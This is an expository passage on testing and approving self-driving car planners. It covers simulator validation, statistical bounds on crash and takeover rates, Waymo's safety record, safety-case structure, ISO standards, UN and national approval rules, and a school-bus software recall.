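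Ignoring rear-end collisions in log replay makes sense if the ego vehicle is only half a second behind the recording. But a planner that brakes sharply for no reason causes the same collisions, and some real drivers behind it would not stop in time. A tester could separate the two cases by replacing the recorded car behind with a simulated driver who reacts after a realistic delay. If that driver also hits the ego vehicle, the braking is probably dangerous.

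Reactive traffic has a different weakness, in that it may favour a planner that uses the same formula as the simulated drivers. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges this possibility in nuPlan, where the simulated drivers follow a formula similar to the Intelligent Driver Model. *nuPlan-R* later found that rule-based planners lost their advantage among more realistic drivers, which supports this suspicion. According to Tomov and colleagues, training a planner among simple reactive cars can also make it ignore the traffic behind it, while training it in log replay can make it too reluctant to brake.

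Simulated drivers with rewards learned by IRL could be more realistic, since they would yield, tailgate and cut in about as often as recorded drivers do. But they may share the planner's errors. If both have wrongly learned from the same recordings that going first at a junction makes the other car yield, the simulated drivers will yield as the planner predicts, and the test will make the error look correct.

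Self-play always has this problem because copies of the planner drive all the cars. Testers can reduce the risk by training the simulated drivers on recordings from another city, giving them features that the planner lacks, or adding some drivers that never yield.

### Checking the simulator against the road

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with measurements. They can brake a real car and a simulated one from the same speed and compare the stopping distances. They can also check whether simulated traffic has the same range of gaps, speeds and hard braking as recordings of real traffic that were not used to build the simulator. The most direct check is whether results in the simulator predict results on the road.

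Motional's tests allow such a check because Tomov and colleagues counted brake taps the same way in both places. A brake tap is a moment when braking increases faster than 4.25 metres per second cubed.

| Planner | Full-software simulation: brake taps per scene | Road: miles per brake tap |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| DriveIRL | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.32 | 1.03 |
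| TreeIRL | 0.22 | 1.11 |

DriveIRL had the fewest brake taps in simulation but the most on the road. The others ranked in the same order in both, though the differences between them on the road are too small to mean much. Because the team hand-picked difficult scenes for the simulation, the two columns should match in ranking but not in values, so DriveIRL's change in rank is unexpected.

Tomov and colleagues attribute DriveIRL's rougher ride on the road mainly to sudden braking during takeovers, but takeovers probably explain only part of it. At one brake tap every 0.43 miles, there were about 150 taps over the 64.3 miles, compared with 45 safety takeovers. If each takeover caused one tap, more than 100 taps would remain, still the highest rate of the four. The particular drives may also have mattered, since the same planner and smoothing program had a brake tap only every 1.57 miles in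 an earlier 40.8-mile test.

Full-software simulation is meant to catch faults that arise between programs, but it can miss their severity. When the team paired the search alone with Lab2Car, the slower of its two smoothing programs, brake taps in simulation were about as frequent as with the faster one (0.29 and 0.27 per scene), but on the road they were two and a half times as frequent. Tomov and colleagues suspect a timing fault. The search assumed that the car had already carried out its last command. While Lab2Car was still working on one plan, the search ran several more times and increased the braking command each time. When Lab2Car caught up, it received a command for harsh braking that the scene did not require. A simulation of the planner alone could not show this fault, because it has no second program running at a different speed.

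### From the test track to the public road

A closed track lets engineers repeat one emergency with a real car. They could, for example, pull a foam car into the lane 8 metres ahead and measure how soon the test car detects it and how hard it brakes on a wet surface. DriveIRL's safety filter relies on assumed values for such quantities. However, the evidence covers only that manoeuvre, and even if the test car avoids the foam car in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a car with that failure rate would pass all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

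Testing on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody anticipated, with a safety driver who takes over to prevent crashes. Engineers can replay a takeover in a simulator, as Motional did, to find out whether a crash would have followed without it, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Road testing has its own dangers. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation that found dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in a year, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. Sudden braking can therefore affect safety as well as comfort.

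### Searching for rare failures

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic wastes most of its time on uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, looks for failures directly. A search program controls the disturbances, such as how hard the car ahead brakes and how late the sensors notice. Among all sequences of disturbances x₁, x₂, … that end in a collision, it looks for the one with the largest

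Σ ln p(x_t),

where p is the probability of each disturbance in normal traffic. The search can use the same tree method as TreeIRL, with the tester's disturbances in place of the planner's actions.

The probabilities keep the search from returning only extremely unlikely events. Suppose the planner crashes if the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which happens once in a million encounters. It also crashes if the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which happens once in a hundred encounters, and the sensors detect the braking a second late, which happens once in a thousand. If the braking and the delay are independent, they occur together once in 100,000 encounters. The search should report this combination because it is ten times as likely as the harder braking. Engineers can use the result to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how often the planner crashes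 overall.

Importance sampling estimates the overall crash rate by making dangerous events more common in the simulator, then giving each resulting crash less weight. Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one encounter out of 100,000, and the planner crashes in one out of ten of those stops. The crash rate is then one per million encounters, and ordinary simulation would need about 50 million encounters to estimate it to within roughly 14%.

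If the simulator instead makes the car ahead stop in half of all encounters, 1,000 runs contain about 500 emergency stops and 50 crashes. Each crash gets the weight

(real probability of the stop) / (simulated probability) = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002,

and the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million. The precision is the same, with about 50,000 times fewer runs.

This speed-up holds only if the tester has chosen the right events. Suppose the planner also crashes once in every 100,000 ordinary encounters because it sometimes misreads a shadow. The true crash rate is then eleven times as high. But the 1,000 runs include only 500 ordinary encounters, so they have a 0.5% chance of containing such a crash, and the estimate will almost certainly still be one in a million.

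Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to choose the dangerous events. Such cars learn very little from harmless seconds of driving, so the team kept only the critical moments in the training data. The method weights the crashes by importance sampling. The team reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation, and also used the method on test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated ones.

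A model of ordinary traffic is still needed to give the real probability of each manoeuvre. A maximum-entropy reward could provide this, since it assigns every manoeuvre a probability. That probability depends exponentially on the reward, so an error of 2.3 in the reward of a dangerous cut-in changes the estimated rate of the resulting crashes by a factor of ten. The learned reward is least certain for dangerous cut-ins because recordings contain few of them.

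### What a number of miles can show

If takeovers occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

λ = ln 20 / m, or about 3/m.

TreeIRL needed no takeovers for cut-ins in 268.4 miles, so the 95% upper bound on its takeover rate is about one per 90 miles. The search alone also needed none, in 115.8 miles, for a bound of one per 39 miles. Filtered DriveIRL needed two in 87.9 miles. If TreeIRL and filtered DriveIRL had the same true rate, there would be about a 6% chance of both takeovers occurring with filtered DriveIRL. These drives therefore don't firmly establish that TreeIRL handles cut-ins better.

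The difference in all safety takeovers is clearer. Filtered DriveIRL's rate was 2.6 times TreeIRL's, based on 13 and 15 takeovers. An approximate 95% interval for this ratio is

2.6 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/15)), or 1.3 to 5.6.

TreeIRL's advantage is therefore probably real but could be small. Takeovers may also cluster, because a nervous safety driver or a busy evening can produce several in a row. If clustering doubled the variance of the logarithm of the ratio, the interval would widen to 0.9 to 7.6, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

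Showing that a self-driving car crashes no more often than human drivers do takes far more driving. The table applies the same formula to four human rates. The top two cover surface streets in four American urban areas and come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The rate for serious injuries is Waymo's published benchmark for its own cities. The last is the national death rate used in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report.

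| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to police | 4.06 | 0.74 million |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 | 2.0 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs roughly 96 deaths. No developer can drive that far before deployment, so evidence about deaths has to come from simulation, less severe crashes, or public roads after launch.

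### The crash record of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with police records for human drivers in the same cities. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate of 3.77. It also reports an 82% lower rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and a 95% lower rate of crashes with a serious injury or death.

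The human injury rate includes an adjustment for the about 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, so the overall finding doesn't depend on it. Waymo also weights the human rate toward the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

Teoh and colleagues used the same federal crash reports, but the three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, they counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

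The size of the advantage depends heavily on which human benchmark is used. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting toward busy streets. This weighting is reasonable in principle, but it makes the result depend on how well the weighting works.

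The City Journal opinion article *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* describes a more demanding comparison by two New York transport groups. Waymo had three crashes with deaths or serious injuries in 220 million miles. New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars had 16 in 1.75 billion miles, a lower rate. But the groups' confidence intervals for the two rates overlap widely, and Waymo had about a third as many injury crashes per mile. New York's streets are also slower than those of many other American cities, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the driver from the effect of the place.

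Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo would need about a billion miles before anyone could judge its effect on deaths. At the human drivers' rate in the IIHS data, 220 million miles would produce about five fatal crashes. City Journal reports two for Waymo. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 14% of the time, so the present figures support Koopman's caution. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles.

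*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries comes from empty cars.

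Koopman also objects that a car that stops unexpectedly can endanger others. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its vehicle, so the comparison leaves out a collision between two drivers swerving around a stopped Waymo car. The effect of sudden stops may be visible in the crashes it does include. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for the 40% figure includes zero. Log replay is poorly suited to studying this problem because testers tend to dismiss collisions from behind.

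Fleets other than Waymo's are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and the others release little or none. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more crashes than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

### Why a good record doesn't transfer

Waymo's record is evidence about Waymo's cars, on the streets where they drove, with the software they had. It is almost no evidence about a planner like TreeIRL, which has different sensors, forecasts and candidate trajectories. It also doesn't show whether learned rewards are safe, since Waymo hasn't said that it uses IRL.

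A company's cars can show new faults when they drive in new places. The newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones. Federal data showed no crashes linked to this problem in Phoenix, so that city's crash statistics would not have revealed it. Waymo's main comparison also covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow.

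Software updates create a similar problem. Waymo pools all its software versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of injury crashes and drives 5 million miles. It would have about 6.7 such crashes instead of 3.4, and a standard statistical test would detect the change only about one time in three. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Waymo therefore uses the crash record as a check after deployment and decides on each new version by other methods in its safety case.

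Retraining DriveIRL's scorer on new data would raise the same question on a smaller scale, because the earlier takeover rates would come from a network that no longer drives the car. Engineers can still reuse the test scenes, and if they run both versions through the same ones, neither gets easier traffic, so they need fewer scenes to detect a difference. They should also compare the results scene by scene, because the overall collision rate would stay the same if the retrained scorer avoided eight old collisions but caused eight new ones in scenes the car used to handle safely.

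## Safety cases, standards and regulatory approval

Scene-by-scene comparisons, road miles and proofs about a safety filter each cover only part of a self-driving car's safety. Someone has to decide whether together they justify letting the car drive with nobody at the wheel. Developers set out their reasons in a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

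### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the planner avoids cars that cut in at least 8 metres ahead". Evidence is a test result, a measurement, a proof or a record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions it depends on.

The argument matters because the same evidence can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. TreeIRL's drives in Las Vegas included no takeovers for cut-ins, which supports the claim that such takeovers are uncommon on those roads, but not the claim that the planner handles sudden cut-ins safely. A safety case must also address evidence against its claims, such as TreeIRL's collisions in simulated cut-ins. TreeIRL's developers could argue that some of these collisions were unavoidable for any planner, but they would have to calculate for each one whether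 full braking from the moment the other car appeared would have prevented it.

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can directly support each one. A reviewer then looks for false sub-claims and for dangers that none of the sub-claims covers.

### A short safety case for a planner with a learned scorer

Suppose a company wants to run a planner like DriveIRL without a safety driver on city streets, in daylight and dry weather. The street type, daylight and weather define the operational design domain. The top claim of the safety case is that the planner creates no unreasonable risk for passengers or other road users within that domain.

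*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable" risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the insurance institute's data, so the company might allow 0.3 for crashes caused by the planner and leave the rest for failures in perception, brakes and all other parts.

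| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations show driving worth imitating, in the conditions of use | Source of the recordings, counts of rare scenes, checks for speeding and tailgating | Drivers reacted to things the sensors did not record |
| The learned reward ranks safe candidates above dangerous ones | Tests on pairs of trajectories, agreement between scorers trained on separate data | Rewards that fit the same data can disagree in a new scene |
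| Run-time checks remove dangerous candidates that the scorer would choose | Proof of the rule, measured braking and delays, trials with deliberately bad candidates | The checks use the same list of objects as the scorer |
| The tests represent the conditions of use | Comparison of simulator and road, track tests, road miles with confidence intervals | Simulated drivers may not react as real ones do |
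| Monitoring will reveal a problem before it does much harm | Logged events, fixed thresholds, a named person who can stop the fleet | Serious crashes are too rare to give an early warning |

The sub-claim about run-time checks shows how much evidence a single row can require. Suppose the scorer would choose a dangerous candidate once every 1,000 miles without the filter. If every miss by the filter leads to an injury crash, the filter can miss no more than 3 in 10,000 of these candidates. If engineers test 1,000 of them and the filter removes them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 3 in 1,000, ten times the limit. They need about 10,000 trials without a miss. The trials must also use dangerous candidates that the scorer actually rates highly, because a forecasting error that causes the high rating may also cause the filter to miss the danger.

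The learned reward is the weakest part of the safety case, because engineers have no true reward to compare it with. A careful company would therefore argue that the car stays safe even when the scorer ranks trajectories badly, as in the calculation above. However, this argument covers only the dangers that someone has written a check for. DriveIRL's filter checks the gap to the vehicle ahead, so it would pass a trajectory that overtakes a stopped school bus in the next lane if no vehicle was in the way. For that danger, the safety case would have to rely on the scorer again or add another rule.

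### Where a learned reward falls under the standards

Standards bodies have published several documents that help companies organise this evidence. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The cause of the danger determines which one applies, and a single event, such as braking too late when another vehicle cuts in, can have several causes.

One possible cause is a hardware fault. Computers usually store a weight of 0.5 as 32 binary digits, and if radiation flips one particular digit, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The feature with that weight would then decide every ranking. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers dangers from faults. Engineers using it rate each danger by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be. For the scorer, the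 remedies include error-correcting memory and a check that the stored weights have not changed.

The scorer may also run as designed and still score a gap that is too small above a safer one. ISO 26262 is of little help here because no component has failed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers these dangers under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for the conditions that trigger them, such as a closer cut-in than any in the training data, and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Most errors in a learned reward fall under this standard. The EU regulation makes the same distinction, using "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for dangers without a system fault.

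ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers how developers specify, collect and check training data, train and test a model, and argue that it is safe. If the scorer gives small gaps higher scores because the recorded drivers knew something the sensors did not record, a data review under ISO/PAS 8800 is the most likely way to discover this.

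ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system, from design to verification and validation. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists the 2025 edition as current. Under this standard, the scorer is one component whose errors the rest of the car has to tolerate. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case itself. It lists topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

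None of these documents contains a ready-made argument for a single machine-learning component. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for building such an argument, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages would apply to a scorer as follows.

1. Scope: describe what the scorer does in the car and which dangers it can contribute to.
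2. Requirements: turn these into testable statements, for example that a candidate ending half a metre from a stopped car never outranks a similar one ending 3 metres away.
3. Data: show that the demonstrations are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for these requirements.
4. Learning: justify the network, the loss and the labels. DriveIRL's developers could cite the rise in collisions when they left unsafe candidates among the labels.
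5. Verification: test the requirements on data that played no part in training.
6. Deployment: test the scorer inside the complete car, where faults such as TreeIRL's timing problem with its slower smoothing program appear.

The method structures the safety argument but cannot supply missing evidence. In the data stage, deciding whether a dataset is complete requires a judgement about scenes that nobody has recorded.

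### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully self-driving vehicles. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes on identical rules because two treaties with different members govern the subject. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries, Britain and Japan, an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and the other members recognise the approval. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

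UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It will therefore probably take effect at the end of January 2027, although electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected this within about a month. Global Technical Regulation 26, the version under the 1998 agreement, commits each member only to start its own national process. A country that decides it cannot adopt the rules must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety agency.

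The rules require a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as claims, arguments and evidence showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also store driving data, report incidents and run a safety management system, which is a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and reducing risks. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* says that authorities will use documents, audits, simulation, track tests and drives in real traffic in their assessments.

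The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association, reports three requirements in the draft that are directly relevant to a learned reward.

The system must comply with traffic rules. A planner that has learned speeding from human drivers breaks this requirement, so the company would have to remove speeding from the demonstrations or override the reward with a fixed speed limit.

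The system must also drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Many of the drivers in the demonstrations may have been neither competent nor careful. GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulation documents, summarises draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to show this level of safety, provided they select and process any driver data appropriately. A company could use a model of human driving as the benchmark, but if it trained the benchmark and the scorer on the same recordings, both would contain the same bad habits and the comparison would not reveal them.

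Finally, the system's driving must not cause collisions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and fail-safe planning have a similar aim, so a company that uses either as a run-time check could offer the proofs behind that check as evidence. The safety case would need separate evidence for the proofs' assumptions about perception and other drivers.

### Who approves the car

| Place | Who decides | Main evidence | Is a safety case compulsory? |
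|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, from 2027 | A national approval authority | Safety management audit, safety case, tests, monitoring | Yes |
| European Union | A national approval authority or its technical service | Safety concept, chosen scenarios, test results, reports from use | Yes in substance, as documents showing no unreasonable risk |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Evidence that the car passes a legal self-driving test | The 2024 Act leaves the details to regulations |
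| United States, federal | The manufacturer | Compliance with vehicle standards, crash reports | No |
| California | The state's motor vehicle department | Permit application, test record, incident reports | The department proposed this in 2025 |
| China | The industry ministry, with local authorities for road use | Tests and trials, with national standards in preparation | Depends on the new standards |

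In the EU, the manufacturer must select nominal, critical and failure scenarios and state its acceptance criteria. For the planner in the earlier examples, the 16-metre cut-in might be a nominal scenario, the 8-metre one a critical scenario, and either of them with a failed lidar a failure scenario. Vehicle approval alone does not allow a taxi service, because member states keep the right to regulate driverless traffic on their roads. Registrations are also capped at 1,500 a year for each type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment on 24 March 2026 removed the cap for automated valet parking, but not for robotaxis.

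Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose proposals the Act largely follows, had recommended that applicants for authorisation submit a safety case. The government planned pilot services from spring 2026 and the full scheme for the second half of 2027.

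Under American federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards instead of seeking approval first. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not the quality of automated driving. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. In December 2024 the agency proposed a voluntary review programme, described in Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024). On 31 July 2026 it began consulting on new voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, and comments stay open for a year.

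States decide who may operate on their roads, so California's permits matter more to a robotaxi company than any federal approval. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

China helped to draft the UN rules and is writing mandatory standards based on them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no person within their operating conditions. At the UN working group in January 2026, China's delegate also described a national rule with additional provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs'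 *ADS* (2026). A safety case written for Europe will therefore probably not be enough in China.

### A recall over school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a car stop beside a bus and then drive around the front of it. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 more cases. NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the incidents and its software changes, and to say whether it would recall the cars. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars, having installed an update in November. The Austin district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

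The Atlanta car had evidently detected the bus as an obstacle, since the car stopped and then steered around it. This does not show whether the car failed to recognise the stop signal or recognised it and drove on anyway. Waymo has not said that it uses learned rewards, so the case is not evidence about them in particular.

It does show a kind of failure that the model safety case above could miss. None of DriveIRL's six features represents a bus's stop signal. If no child is visible and the next lane is clear, the car can pass the bus at a legal speed with little jerk and no predicted collision, so the scorer has no basis for ranking waiting above passing. The filter would not block the pass, and simulations that count collisions would record it as a success. To cover this danger, the company needs a sub-claim about traffic rules, a list of the rules that apply in each city, and test scenes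 for each rule.

### Retraining the scorer

Suppose the company adds recordings of drivers waiting for school buses, gives the scorer a new feature for the stop signal, and retrains it. All of the network's parameters may change, so the new version could behave differently even in scenes without a bus.

The company can keep its checks of the old recordings and has to examine only the new ones. It has to produce all the evidence about the learned reward again, which takes little effort for automatic tests on pairs of trajectories but much more for anything that needs human judgement. The proof of the filter's rule still holds, but the filter's measured miss rate is no longer valid because the new scorer may favour different dangerous candidates. Earlier comparisons between simulator and road remain useful, but the earlier road miles no longer count as evidence.

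Before release, the company can run the new scorer in cars that the old one still controls and compare their choices. At ten planning cycles a second, a 2% disagreement rate would produce 720 disagreements an hour. Engineers could not review them all, so they would start with those in which the new choice leaves less room. This comparison is open-loop, so the company also needs closed-loop simulation.

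The rules for updates determine how much of this an authority sees. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to define an identification number for the software relevant to approval. It treats vehicles as the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the design of the driving system. A retrained scorer with an unchanged architecture might count as the same design even though the vehicle drives differently, so the manufacturer and the authority need to agree beforehand which changes require a new assessment.

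In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to a UN group on artificial intelligence that authorities audit how a company manages its models' data, testing, change control and monitoring. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs, is to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would suit a company that retrains every month. But such an audit shows that the company tests its scorers, not that a particular scorer passed. The proposal would be safer if the company also had to set its test scenes and pass marks in advance and report the results for each release.

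### Monitoring after release

Crashes are too rare to reveal most bad updates quickly, so operators can monitor more frequent events, such as very short gaps to other vehicles. If these happen once every 100 miles and a new scorer doubles the rate, the fleet will record about 100 in 5,000 miles instead of 50, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

Short gaps are a useful safety measure only if they are related to crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation on whether they are, based on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88%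 of the time.

An indicator of this quality could catch about 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 contains a crash, only about one flagged stretch in 2,500 will contain one. The indicator is therefore good for comparing two software versions over many miles but poor for judging a single event. A company that trains its scorer on time to collision should also monitor another indicator, because the scorer may have learned to keep time to collision high without making the car safer.

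Incident reporting lets an authority see the same problem across several companies. The UN rules require reports of "critical" and "significant" occurrences. The Alliance objects that the draft thresholds are too broad: "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and a minor bump that damages a sensor could lead to a tow. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing reporting order. But reports triggered by injuries or damage would have missed the school-bus violations, which a bystander's video and a school district's records revealed. A duty to report repeated traffic violations would cover such cases and produce few trivial reports.

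### Self-certification or independent approval

Like its critics, the Alliance supports structured safety cases and supported adoption of the UN regulation, but it opposes requiring manufacturers to pass a review before selling a car. It argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff for such reviews, and that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. The draft also sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeals, so a review could delay cars that would have prevented crashes. The Alliance thinks audits after release would be a better use of officials' time.

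Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The manufacturer alone would then decide whether its system was safe enough. The Center for Auto Safety (2026) raised a similar objection to the draft SELF DRIVE Act, telling Congress that the bill would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

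The school-bus recall gives some support to each side. NHTSA has no power of prior approval, yet it obtained a recall within about two months of opening its investigation. But the cars had already passed about 20 buses, and a child could have been crossing in front of any of them. Prior approval would have prevented this only if the assessors had tested for school buses and the fault was already present in the version they examined.

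Deciding how much of a safety case to disclose is a harder problem. In an honest safety case, the company identifies the weakest part of its argument. The Alliance fears that American courts would treat such passages as admissions of fault, so it asks for legal protection of internal safety analyses. Without some protection, companies have a reason to write less candid safety cases, but full protection would keep important evidence from people injured by the cars. A regulator could read the complete safety case in confidence while the company publishes its claims and test results.

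The Alliance's point about capacity is weaker for a separate scorer than for a whole car. An assessor who cannot follow the network's internal workings can still submit thousands of pairs of trajectories, including some from scenes the developer never considered, and check which of each pair the scorer ranks higher. A small team with a simulator can do this. The same test cannot be run on an end-to-end network that outputs only a single trajectory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked the UN working group in October 2026 to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident.
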